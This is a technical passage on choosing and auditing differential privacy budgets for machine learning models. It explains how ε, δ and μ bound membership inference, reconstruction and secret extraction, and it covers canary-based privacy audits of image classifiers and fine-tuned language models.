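Once a developer has specified the attacker and the harm, they can calculate a limit on how often the attacker will succeed. This takes at least two numbers, ε and the attacker's baseline success. In Cyffers's survey example, recording the truth 75% of the time took an ε of about 1.1 with two possible answers but 9.3 with 3,790 emoji. If there are K possible answers, the survey records the true one with probability

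e^ε / (K − 1 + e^ε)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The true emoji is e^ε times as likely to come out as any particular wrong one, but there are 3,789 wrong ones. To be right three times out of four, the survey needs e^ε to be 3 × 3,789.

If all answers are equally likely, the baseline probability of success, p, is 1 in 2 for the yes-or-no question and 1 in 3,790 for the emoji.

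### The odds rule

The Bayes' rule argument for membership inference works for any guess about someone's secret. Without the model, the guess would have been right with probability p, so its odds were p to 1 − p. Under pure differential privacy, seeing the model can multiply these odds by at most e^ε, because a right guess and a wrong one correspond to datasets that differ only in this person's record. Turning the odds back into a probability gives the limit that Swanberg and colleagues use:

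e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

The emoji survey reaches this limit exactly when all the emoji are equally popular. The table gives the limit for different kinds of secrets, assuming the numbers are random.

| Baseline success | Example | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Whether a record was in the data | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99995 |
| 1 in 100 | Two-digit number | 0.027 | 0.36 | 0.9955 |
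| 1 in 10,000 | Four-digit PIN | 0.00027 | 0.0054 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a million | Six-digit code | 0.0000027 | 0.000055 | 0.022 |
| 1 in 10 billion | Ten-digit number | 0.0000000003 | 0.000000005 | 0.000002 |

At ε = 10, the guarantee is practically worthless for a secret two-digit number but very strong for a ten-digit one, so no single label, such as "reasonable", can describe both.

These limits use the ε for replacing a record. If a developer reports ε = 10 for adding or removing a record, the ε for replacing one can be as high as 20. An attacker's belief in a one-in-a-million guess could then rise to 99.8%, rather than the 2.2% limit for ε = 10.

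### Reconstruction robustness

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gave the standard definition of reconstruction robustness. A training method is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack can recover the target record to within error η with a probability above γ. This must hold whatever the other records are, even if the attacker knows all of them. A probability distribution over possible records describes what the attacker believes before the attack.

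In this setting, the baseline is the success rate of the best single guess that the attacker could fix in advance. Balle and colleagues write it κ (kappa) and prove that, under pure differential privacy,

γ ≤ κ × e^ε

Multiplying the baseline probability by e^ε is simpler than the odds rule and gives almost the same result when the baseline is small enough, but it is useless for more predictable secrets. With a baseline of 1 in 10,000 and ε = 10, it gives 2.2, which isn't a valid probability, while the odds rule gives 0.69.

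Balle and colleagues also trained a neural network to take the weights of an image classifier and output the one training image that the attacker didn't know. The attack worked well on ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. Training the classifiers with differential privacy stopped the attack even at a large ε, and hardly reduced their accuracy. With strong privacy, the network still produced realistic digits, but they didn't match the unknown image.

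They also proved a converse, that a training method is differentially private if it protects the record strictly enough against attackers who have narrowed it down to any two candidates. The small values of ε therefore come from planning for attackers who already know nearly everything. Against an attacker who knows much less, a larger ε can give the same protection.

### The trade-off curve and μ

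The odds rule uses only ε, so it discards a lot of information about the noise. A membership attacker can err by accusing someone whose record was not in the data (a false alarm) or by overlooking someone whose record was (a miss). An attacker can avoid all misses by accusing everybody, or all false alarms by accusing nobody. The trade-off curve, f, gives the lowest miss rate any attacker can achieve at each false-alarm rate.

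A single pair of ε and δ gives only a rough outline of this curve, made of straight lines. When training adds Gaussian noise, the true curve is smooth and usually leaves the attacker worse off than the outline suggests. Gaussian differential privacy describes such a curve with one number, μ (mu). If a method has μ = 1, attacking it is at least as hard as looking at a single measurement and deciding which of two bell curves it came from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 1 apart. An attacker who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% can then detect at most 9% of members. In symbols,

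f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where α is the false-alarm rate and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. DP-SGD with random sampling doesn't follow this formula exactly, but software can calculate its curve numerically.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, used the curve to limit several kinds of attack with one formula:

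success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The proof turns any attack into a membership test by treating a correct guess of the secret as a signal that the target's record was in the training data. A model trained without the record can't reveal anything about the secret that the attacker didn't already know, so the attack succeeds against it no more often than the baseline. The test's false-alarm rate is therefore at most the baseline, and its detection rate is the attack's success rate when the record is included. The trade-off curve limits the detection rate for a given false-alarm rate, so it also limits the attack's success rate.

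This can make a large difference. Gaussian noise with ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has a μ of about 2, which gives the following limits:

| Baseline success | Pure differential privacy, ε = 10 | Gaussian noise, ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.99995 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9955 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.043 |
| 1 in a million | 0.022 | 0.0029 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.000002 | 0.000006 |

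For most secrets, Gaussian noise gives a much tighter limit than pure differential privacy does, because the ε at a tiny δ describes the rare, most revealing outcomes of training, and a typical outcome reveals far less. For the least predictable secrets, in the last row, pure differential privacy gives the tighter limit because it strictly caps the evidence in any outcome. Gaussian noise has no such cap, so δ matters more than ε for these secrets.

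The general formula is also too cautious for yes-or-no secrets. Kulynych and colleagues' version for two possible values lowers the limit from 98% to 84% at a baseline of even odds, if μ covers replacing a record. Swanberg and colleagues later derived tighter limits for Gaussian noise at other baselines.

Kulynych and colleagues applied their limit to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They asked how much the release could raise an attacker's success rate, at the baseline where the increase is largest. A standard calculation from ε and δ gives more than 99 percentage points. Balle and colleagues' method, which uses a more detailed measure called Rényi differential privacy, gives 73, and the trade-off curve gives 52. The noise is the same in all three calculations, so the results differ only because each calculation uses a different amount of the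 available information about it.

If the census curve is Gaussian, a 52-point increase corresponds to a μ of about 1.41. The increase is largest when an attacker's baseline chance of success is 24%, which could rise to 76%. That is still a serious risk for anyone whose secret is easy to guess.

### A disease that affects one person in 10,000

Kulynych and colleagues also considered an attacker who uses the state-level release to infer whether someone has a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The example is hypothetical, since the census doesn't ask about health. They say the attacker's success would rise by less than 0.001 percentage points.

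This figure is easy to misread because the baseline is the success rate of the best guess, which is that a person doesn't have the disease. That guess is right 99.99% of the time, so no attack could add more than 0.01 percentage points. With μ = 1.41, the general formula gives an upper bound of almost 0.01 points, which is higher than the stated figure. But the special formula for yes-or-no secrets bounds the gain at less than a billionth of a point, so the claim holds. The release almost never contains enough evidence to overcome odds of 9,999 to 1, so the attacker can hardly do better than guess that nobody has the disease.

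But an insurer or a blackmailer may want a short list of people who are unusually likely to be ill, regardless of the test's overall accuracy. The next table shows how well the best possible test could do at μ = 1.41, depending on how many healthy people the attacker is willing to flag by mistake.

| Healthy people flagged | Ill people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|
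| 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.04% | 4.0% |

Among ten million people, 1,000 would have the disease. With the middle setting, the attacker would flag about 1,000 healthy people and 10 or 11 ill ones. Each flagged person would have a 1% chance of being ill, about 100 times the chance before the release. With the strictest setting, the chance would be 400 times what it was before the release, but the attacker would probably not find any ill people.

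The same release can add almost nothing to the attacker's overall accuracy but greatly raise suspicion about a few people. Whether a 1% suspicion does harm depends on what the attacker does with it. It wouldn't convince a court, but it might be enough for an insurer to refuse cover.

At ε = 10.6, the odds rule would allow an even stronger suspicion, since the odds could rise from 1 to 9,999 to about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But with Gaussian noise, evidence that strong would arise for an ill person only about once in 200 billion releases. All these figures assume an attacker who knows every other record, so they are upper limits on what a real insurer could infer.

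### One ε, two chances of reconstruction

An attacker's chance of success can differ even when ε, δ and the baseline are the same. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, studied an attacker who has a shortlist of candidates for the missing record. For example, an attacker who wants the four digits on a car's licence plate in a training photograph has 10,000 candidates. With two candidates, the task is about as easy as membership inference. Longer lists represent attackers who know less.

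Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows all the other records. The attack works as follows:

1. Subtract the known records' gradients from each update, which leaves the target's gradient plus noise.
2. Calculate the gradient that each candidate would have produced at that step.
3. Measure how closely each candidate's gradient lines up with what was left, and add up the results over all the steps.
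4. Choose the candidate with the highest total.

The true record lines up a little at every step, while the noise is random and tends to cancel out. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten candidates, this attack came very close to the theoretical limit that Hayes and colleagues calculated from the DP-SGD settings. The limit for this attacker therefore could not be much lower.

They then fixed ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and trained for 100 steps on handwritten digits, again with ten candidates. They varied the probability that each record enters a batch and adjusted the noise to keep ε the same. At a probability of 1%, the limit on the attacker's success was about 20%, and the attack achieved 15%. At 99%, the limit was about 35%, and the attack achieved 32%. The odds rule would give a limit of 86% in both cases.

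This happens because two trade-off curves can match at the reported ε and δ but differ everywhere else. A developer who compares two training runs by ε alone could choose the one that gives this attacker twice the chance of success. This attacker is very strong, though, and Hayes and colleagues didn't test whether the gap is as wide for an attacker who sees only the finished model.

### Secrets with many possible values

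*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2023) studies secrets with a fixed list of possible values, such as gene types or identity numbers. It measures the attacker's advantage, which is the share of the gap between the baseline success rate and 100% that the attacker closes by using the model. If the baseline is 50% and the attacker reaches 75%, the advantage is 0.5.

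Guo and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory which implies that someone who learns only a little about a secret with many equally likely values must often guess it wrong. For a given advantage, the ε that a developer can allow grows with the logarithm of the number of values. They calculate that recovering one of ten billion values at ε = 23 is about as hard as membership inference at ε = 1. They use a version of ε that averages over outcomes, but the odds rule gives nearly the same answer, 22.9. Each extra random digit in a secret therefore raises the allowable ε by about 2.3.

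Few real secrets are that random, so Guo and colleagues' test on medical data is more informative. They trained a linear model to predict patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on a gene with three types, and added noise to the model's parameters. An attacker who always guesses the most common type is right 36.7% of the time. At an ε of about 2, the odds rule limits the attacker's success rate to 81%. Guo and colleagues' analysis lowers that limit to about 43%, an advantage of about 0.1. The model's predictions remained satisfactory at this ε.

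This lower limit came from training three versions of the model for each patient, one per gene type, and measuring how much the parameters changed. The gene had little influence on the model, so a moderate amount of noise could hide it. The result is specific to those patients and that gene, so a hospital with different data would have to repeat the calculation rather than assume that 43% is the limit whenever ε is 2.

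In another test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on a single sentence that ended in a secret token, chosen at random from 50,256 tokens. The advantage could be at most about 0.5 with a budget of 6 on their averaged scale, which corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 20 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their actual attack achieved a smaller advantage.

### Whole images and other large records

The same reasoning explains why reconstructing an entire image can require a very large budget. Suppose the attacker knows only that a record is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. The record is then a random point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The chance that a fixed guess falls within a distance of one half is at most (1/2)^d, because the volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. With 100 numbers, this baseline is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and ε = 50 raises it to only about 4 in a billion.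 Balle and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the attacker's chance of success is negligible whenever ε is small compared with d.

They did not prove that a budget larger than d is dangerous. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues supplied that proof in September 2026 with the transition described earlier, where the budget ρ is roughly equal to d. They also extended the proof that accurate reconstruction is impossible at smaller budgets beyond simple cases like the ball. Like Bourne and Allison's theorem, this proof compares the information that training reveals with the amount an accurate reconstruction needs. Training with a budget of ρ reveals at most ρ units of information (about 1.44 bits each), whatever the training method.

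The result showing when reconstruction is feasible is much narrower. It covers only linear regression, and its proof requires conditions such as having at least about as many training records as dimensions. Under those conditions, the relative squared error is at most proportional to d/ρ. The attacker recovers the record's direction but not its sign or scale, so they may have to choose between a picture and its negative.

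Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also tested how far the transition moves when images are partly predictable, using CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks. They limited the attacker to the s patterns that explain most of the variation among the other images. The attack then began to work when ρ was around s, even though each photograph has 3,072 values. With only ten patterns, the error soon stopped falling, because ten patterns can't describe a photograph in detail. A rough version of a picture can therefore leak at a much smaller budget than the full one. If the rough version is enough to do harm, the developer has to set the budget low enough to protect it.

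Nobody has proved that neural networks trained with DP-SGD become vulnerable at the same point, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave this to future work. Hayes and colleagues' earlier experiments offer some indirect support. When their attacker had no shortlist but saw every update, the attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. Both ranges include the number of values in the image. An attacker who sees only the final weights might need a much larger ε.

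### Many victims and near misses

The limits so far apply to one target, but an attacker can try everyone in the dataset. Swanberg and colleagues showed how to bound the number of victims. Under pure differential privacy, imagine tossing one biased coin for each person, where the chance of heads is the odds-rule limit for that person's secret. The attacker is no more likely to have at least k victims than the tosses are to give at least k heads.

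Suppose a million people each have a random six-digit code in the data. Without the model, an attacker who makes one guess per person will be right about once. With the model, the average number of correct guesses is at most 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 10, the limit is about 21,600, although each person's risk is at most 2.2%. With Gaussian noise at μ = 2, the limit is 2,900. A risk that looks acceptable to each individual may therefore be unacceptable to an organisation that holds a million records.

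These are upper limits, not forecasts. A survey that randomises each answer separately can reach them, but model training combines everyone's gradients before adding noise, which probably makes it much harder to expose everyone at once.

The extra term for a nonzero δ can also be large, up to δ times the number of targets. With a million targets and δ = 10⁻⁵, it can reach 10, and because a probability cannot exceed 1, the theorem then guarantees nothing. For a useful guarantee with that many targets, the developer would need a δ far below one in a million.

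The same formula covers near misses if the analyst replaces the baseline for an exact match with the chance of guessing close enough without the model. For a random nine-digit number, the baseline for an exact match is one in a billion. Allowing up to one wrong digit makes 82 answers acceptable, and allowing up to two makes 2,998. At ε = 10, the limit rises from 1 in 45,000 for an exact match to about 1 in 550 with one wrong digit allowed and 1 in 16 with two. The choice of what counts as harm can therefore change the limit by a factor of thousands.

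### Choosing an honest baseline

All these calculations depend on the baseline, and a developer who sets it too low will underestimate the risk. In the example of the car with the four-digit licence plate, if the attacker has no idea of the number, the odds rule at ε = 4 limits their chance of success to 0.5%. If a witness remembers the first two digits, only 100 possibilities remain, and the limit for the same model rises to 36%.

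Swanberg and colleagues' study of language models shows how hard it can be to estimate the baseline for real text. For nine-digit passwords, they assumed that popularity follows Zipf's law, in which a few choices are extremely common. For names in the Enron emails, they took candidate names from 500 passages and used GPT-2 to estimate how likely each was, given the surrounding words. Their ε of 2.37 for names, which limits the attacker's advantage to 5%, depends on these estimates.

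By the odds rule, an ε of 2.37 corresponds to a baseline of only about 0.5%. A colleague who knew that the sender usually wrote to the same ten people might have a baseline of 10%, and the same 5% target would then require an ε of about 0.42. A current model could also probably guess many of the names more easily than GPT-2, which is old. An ε of 2.37 is therefore reasonable for the modelled attacker, but it would be risky for a company that trains on its own staff's email.

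Kulynych and colleagues warn that developers could choose an unrealistically low baseline for "privacy theater", and call on them to justify their choice transparently. They suggest starting from the kinds of attacker that guidelines on medical data already describe. When guessing a patient's HIV status, a "marketer" with no particular target might know only how common HIV is in the population. A "journalist" investigating one patient could also use the patient's age, neighbourhood and other public facts. When a model will be public, the researchers recommend considering the worst possible baseline instead, as they did for their census figure of 52 points.

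Balle and colleagues suggest that the estimate may not need to be so cautious. Their limit assumes that the attacker knows every other record. Real attackers usually know much less, so some of this safety margin might make up for a baseline that is slightly too low. That is plausible for a hospital whose records are secret. But they left open how large an error the margin could offset, and knowing other people's records doesn't always help an attacker much. A former partner may know nothing about the other patients in a dataset and still guess one patient's diagnosis nine times out of ten.

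## Choosing the noise level and testing the trained model

A developer can also use the odds rule in reverse, by deciding how often they could tolerate an attacker succeeding and then solving for ε. If p is the attacker's baseline success and b is the highest success rate the developer will accept, then

e^ε = b(1/p − 1) / (1 − b)

The right-hand side is the tolerated odds divided by the odds without the model. Suppose a clinic doesn't want an attacker who starts from even odds to become more than 60% sure that someone was a patient. A hospital whose records each contain one of 10,000 equally likely diagnosis codes accepts a 1% chance that an attacker recovers a given patient's code. The owner of an image archive estimates that an attacker has one chance in a trillion of guessing an image closely enough to do harm, and would accept a chance of one in a thousand. Under pure differential privacy,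 these choices allow the following budgets. The last two columns give the correct ε if the estimated baseline was wrong by a factor of 100.

| Secret | Baseline | Tolerated success | Largest ε | Real baseline 100 times lower | Real baseline 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a patient of the clinic | 1 in 2 | 60% | 0.4 | 5.7 | Impossible |
| Diagnosis code | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0 |
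| Image | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 20.7 | 25.3 | 16.1 |

The mistake changes ε by 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), which is less than a quarter of the budget for the image but the whole budget for the diagnosis code. An attacker who can narrow the diagnosis to 100 codes succeeds 1% of the time without the model, so the budget doesn't allow the model to reveal anything more. If a hospital trained at ε = 4.6 anyway, this attacker could succeed up to half the time.

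The clinic is more likely to set its baseline too low. If only one person in 200 in the area is a patient, the developer might use that figure and choose ε = 5.7. A neighbour who has seen someone near the building and is already 50% sure that person is a patient could then become 99.7% sure. It's safer to work out ε for several plausible attackers and use the smallest value. The developer also needs to check the tolerated rate against the size of the dataset, since a 1% chance for each of 50,000 patients allows 500 victims on average.

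The ε values for the diagnosis and the image assume that one record is replaced with another. If the software reports ε for adding or removing a record, as DP-SGD software usually does, the developer should aim for half of each value, about 2.3 and 10.4. The clinic's 0.4 needs no adjustment because membership already concerns whether a record is present or absent.

### Setting ε from tolerated odds

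A statistical agency may not know what its attackers believe beforehand. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, let it set a limit for each possible starting belief. They take the odds that a person has some sensitive trait if that person is in the data, and divide them by the odds if the person is not. The agency states the largest factor, B, by which a release may increase this ratio. Under pure differential privacy, the release can multiply it by at most e^(2ε), so

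ε = ½ ln B

The ½ appears because Pathiraja and Reiter define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a record, whereas changing a person's trait means replacing a record.

They illustrate the method with figures from a genetic study of Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. About half of the 1,095 participants had the disease, compared with roughly 0.125% of the population. An attacker who knows both figures and learns that someone took part would raise their estimate of that person's odds of having the disease by a factor of about 800. The example agency tolerates a further fivefold increase for this attacker, which gives ε = 0.805. Another attacker doesn't know how rare the disease is and sees no difference between participants and other people. For this attacker, the agency tolerates only a doubling, which gives ε = 0.347. The agency has to use 0.347 to protect against both attackers.

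An agency that wants to cover every possible attacker therefore needs to choose only the smallest B it would set for anyone. However, ε doesn't account for what an attacker learns from knowing who took part. In the example, at ε = 0.347, the release can raise an attacker's estimate of the probability that a participant has Crohn's disease from 50% to at most 67%. Learning that the person took part has already raised that estimate from 0.125% to 50%, so keeping the list of participants secret matters more than the exact budget.

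Pathiraja and Reiter assume that one person's presence or diagnosis tells the attacker nothing about the other people in the data, which may be false for families or small datasets. Their formula covers only pure differential privacy, so it doesn't apply directly to DP-SGD. They leave other versions of differential privacy to future work.

### Looking at the people in the dataset

Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, start from the actual records instead. For each person, they calculate how much removing that person's record would change the answer to a query, then add the typical size of the noise. If everyone's total is about the same, nobody's disclosure risk is much higher than anyone else's.

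Suppose a dataset has three patients, one of whom has a certain disease, and an analyst asks how many are ill. Leaving out the ill patient changes the count by 1, and leaving out either of the others changes nothing. Adding the typical noise, 1/ε, to each of these changes gives totals of 1, 1 and 2 at ε = 1, and 10, 10 and 11 at ε = 0.1. The data holder sets a minimum ratio of the lowest total to the highest. If the minimum is 0.9, ε = 1 fails with a ratio of 0.5 and ε = 0.1 passes with about 0.91.

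Zhu and Castro Fernandez tested whether these totals help people choose ε. They asked 56 people who had passed a quiz on differential privacy to pick a value between 0.5 and 5 for each of two queries. Everyone saw how accurate the answers would be, and 27 also saw the range of the totals. For both queries, 19 of those 27 picked 1.5 or 2, while the other 29 people's choices were much more scattered. The totals helped people agree, but this doesn't prove that 1.5 or 2 was the right choice.

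Another 20 people saw histograms of the totals instead of the range, and eight of them picked 3.5 or more for one query. Zhu and Castro Fernandez suggest that the histograms may have reassured them, because all but a few people in the data were well protected.

The method suits counts and averages, but applying it to a neural network would mean retraining the model without each person in turn to see how the result changes. The chosen ε also depends on private records, so publishing it can reveal something about them. In Zhu and Castro Fernandez's basic version, the data holder keeps ε secret, but the released answer can still reveal it. For example, a noisy count of −3,000 would be very unlikely at ε = 1, so a reader could infer that ε was smaller. They also offer a version that uses extra privacy budget to publish ε safely.

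### Calibrating noise to the risk of an attack

The formula at the start of this section usually gives more noise than DP-SGD needs, because it ignores the shape of the trade-off curve. Kulynych and colleagues use the curve to calibrate the noise. The developer chooses the largest acceptable increase in an attacker's success, whatever the baseline, and finds the least noise that keeps the increase within that limit. Standard accounting software can do this, because the largest increase equals the δ it computes at ε = 0.

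Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether short texts were positive or negative, allowing an increase of at most 15 percentage points. For plain Gaussian noise, that limit corresponds to a μ of about 0.38, or an ε of about 1.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. By using the trade-off curve instead of Balle and colleagues' earlier analysis, they could add about 20% less noise. This raised accuracy from 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, to 70%.

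The proven limit on the attacker is the same in both cases, so the gain doesn't come from a weaker definition of privacy. But the result covers only one task at one risk level, where the accuracy curve happened to be steep. A developer whose model already works well would gain less from a 20% cut in noise.

### Accuracy for small groups

Kulynych and colleagues also cite evidence that unnecessary noise harms fairness and makes a model's predictions less consistent. DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, for two reasons. The noise in each update is the same size whether 10,000 patients or 100 contribute to a particular change in the model, so it more easily obscures the contribution of the 100. Clipping can also remove more of the information from unusual patients, because their gradients tend to be longer when the model predicts them badly.

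Overall accuracy can hide this loss. Suppose a small group makes up 5% of the patients in the test data, and noise lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 89%. If accuracy for the other 95% is unchanged, the small group's accuracy has fallen by 20 percentage points. A developer should therefore compare each group's accuracy at different noise levels before choosing a level.

More careful accounting can't fully remove this conflict. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) cites Feldman's proof that, when data contain many rare kinds of example, the most accurate classifier has to memorise some training labels. A model may recognise a rare disease only because it has memorised one of the few patients who had it. In Knolle and colleagues' medical study, rare cases and small groups were often the easiest for attackers to identify. Adding noise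 may therefore reduce accuracy most for the patients who most need its protection.

### When no setting is acceptable

Sometimes even the largest ε that meets the privacy target gives a useless model. The developer can first check whether better accounting would lower ε without any change to the training, as it does in Desfontaines's hospital example, from 42 to 21. More data can also lower ε. By the rough rule for DP-SGD, doubling the number of records with the same batch size and number of steps halves the sampling probability and so roughly halves ε. A simpler task may need less accuracy from the same data, and a hospital can keep a model on its own computers so that fewer people can attack it.

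If none of this is enough, someone has to decide whether to release the model with a weaker guarantee. Desfontaines prefers differential privacy with a large ε to improvised anonymisation, and adds that it is easier to repair after a successful attack. The organisation can lower ε for the next release until the guarantee is meaningful again, whereas an attack that works on k-anonymous data with k = 20 may work just as well with k = 30.

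This argument is weaker when the organisation could keep the data private, because then even a model with a large finite ε creates a risk that didn't exist before. The team may still decide that a better cancer test is worth that risk, but it should record that it relaxed its original target, and why.

### How an attack gives a lower limit on ε

Attacks can help choose the noise level as well as test it. Desfontaines notes that the US Census Bureau used an attack on its own tables when choosing the parameters for the 2020 census, and that LinkedIn did something similar for one of its analytics products.

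A privacy audit works because differential privacy limits the ratio between an attack's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. By measuring both, a tester gets a lower limit on ε. *UniAud* (2025), which proposes an auditing method, gives the rule as

ε ≥ ln(detection rate / false-alarm rate)

If an attack detects 30% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members, ε must be at least 3.4 (ignoring δ, which the tester first subtracts from the detection rate). A developer who had reported ε = 2 would know that something was wrong, such as a mistake in the noise or the clipping.

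The rates are only estimates, so the tester has to allow for chance. Suppose an attack gets every answer right in 1,000 trials with the target's record and 1,000 without it. At 95% confidence, the real false-alarm rate could still be almost 0.4%, so the tester can't prove an ε above about 5.6 with this simple test, even if the model provides no privacy protection. A low result may therefore be due only to the small number of trials.

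Each trial traditionally required training a new model. Aerni and colleagues point out that measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for a single record takes thousands of models. Steinke and colleagues devised an audit that needs only one training run. The tester prepares many artificial records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the attacker guesses which canaries were included, so one model supplies many trials. The lower limit from one run is usually looser than the limit from many runs.

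Earlier versions of these audits turned each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which discarded information about how strong the evidence was. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores. It shows that their sum approximately follows a normal distribution when the tester can see inside DP-SGD, and uses this to prove tighter lower limits from a single run.

### The gap between theory and attacks

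In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) were among the first to measure how far real attacks fall short of what the theory allows. They trained simple classifiers and small neural networks on photographs and on shopping records, with ε from 0.01 to 1,000. They then ran membership attacks and measured leakage as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so 0 means the attack is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

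The theoretical limit on this leakage is 0.46 at ε = 1 and nearly 1 at ε = 10. But for the simple classifier on photographs, the attacks reached only about 0.1 even at ε = 1,000. For the neural network on the same data, the strongest attack reached 0.4. Jayaraman and Evans called the difference a "huge gap" and suggested that the guarantees might be too pessimistic or the attacks too weak.

Much of the gap probably comes from what the attacker can see. Jayaraman and Evans's attackers had only the finished model and some general knowledge about the data, while the later attackers who came close to the theoretical limit had all the powers the theory assumes.

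Their experiments also show that two models with the same ε can carry different risks. At ε = 1,000, one attack had a leakage of 0.034 against a neural network whose developer added up the ε of each step, and 0.277 against a network with tighter accounting. Tighter accounting allows less noise for the same ε, so the second network leaked more, but it was also the only one of the two that had learned anything useful.

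### The people an average hides

Most tests of this kind report how many members an attack finds across the whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues use a deliberately absurd program to show why this is a poor measure. The program reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. If the dataset is large enough, the program passes any test based on averages, even though it gives that person no privacy.

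Ordinary models have a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, to measure the risk to every photograph separately. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members on average, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed photograph. The most exposed examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

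Few developers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues looked for canaries that behave like the most exposed photograph. With 500 randomly mislabelled photographs as canaries, 64 models were enough to get nearly the same result. When they used the 500 most exposed real photographs instead, the measured rate was only 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few photographs.

They then retested five defences that aim to protect privacy without a mathematical guarantee. One scrambles the model's confidence scores. The usual attack, which relies on those scores, found only 2.1% of members, while an attack that used only the predicted labels found almost three times as many. Another defence trains the final model entirely on synthetic images. The attack detected 72.2% of its mislabelled canaries, the second-worst result of the five, although the defence had looked like one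 of the most private on average. Across all five, the new tests found between 2 and more than 50 times as much leakage as tests on random photographs.

DP-SGD did better than all of them, even with budgets far too large to guarantee anything:

| DP-SGD model | Accuracy | Comparison with the other defences |
|---|---|---|
| ε above 3,000 | At least 88% | The best of them leaked 10 times as much, at slightly lower accuracy |
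| ε above 10⁸ | 91% | Those with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much |

These are the 2024 experiments mentioned earlier in support of very large budgets. Like Ziller and colleagues' medical study, they don't show that such budgets are safe. The attacker saw only the finished model, and the tests covered one dataset of small photographs. And when Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it too no longer protected the most exposed images reasonably well.

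### Auditing language models

Auditing a language model requires canaries that the model can memorise but that still resemble real text. Panda and colleagues (2025) proposed repeating a pair of tokens that never occur together in the training data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, instead generate the canaries with the original model, using a setting that makes unlikely words more common. These canaries are odd but mostly readable, and they gave stronger attacks than earlier kinds when the researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails.

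Since these canaries contain nothing private, testers can read them and insert them several times to find out what happens to a secret that several records share. Mitchell and colleagues put 3,000 canaries into the training data, keep another 3,000 out, and run two tests:

- **Membership:** They compare how likely the fine-tuned model finds each canary with how likely the original model found it. This corrects for text that is easy to predict anyway. They report the result as μ.
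- **Reconstruction:** They give the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and check how closely it reproduces the next ten. They then subtract the number of unused canaries that it completes equally well, which removes lucky guesses.

Tests for reconstruction and membership need different canaries. The most effective canaries for reconstruction were less random than the most effective ones for membership, and models with more trainable parameters memorised more random text. A team that uses one kind of canary for both tests may therefore underestimate one of the risks.

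Mitchell and colleagues also audit synthetic text, which some organisations release in place of a model. Earlier tests mostly looked for phrases or word pairs that the synthetic text shared with a canary. The new test trains a second model on the synthetic text and attacks that model, so it can detect influences spread thinly over thousands of documents. Membership attacks still worked well this way and some reconstruction was possible, so releasing synthetic text is not a substitute for private training.

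Secrets are much easier to extract when they are repeated in the training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of four small models, between 1 and 50 times each. The attacker knew the text just before each secret and asked the model to complete it. The table gives the fewest repetitions at which the attack recovered at least half of the secrets.

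| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping without noise | DP-SGD at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

The attack recovered no secrets from the models trained with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee alone can't explain this. The privacy unit was one training example, so by group privacy the guarantee for a secret that occurs 50 times is only ε = 250, which rules out almost nothing. As with images, the noise stopped an attack at a budget too large to guarantee useful protection.

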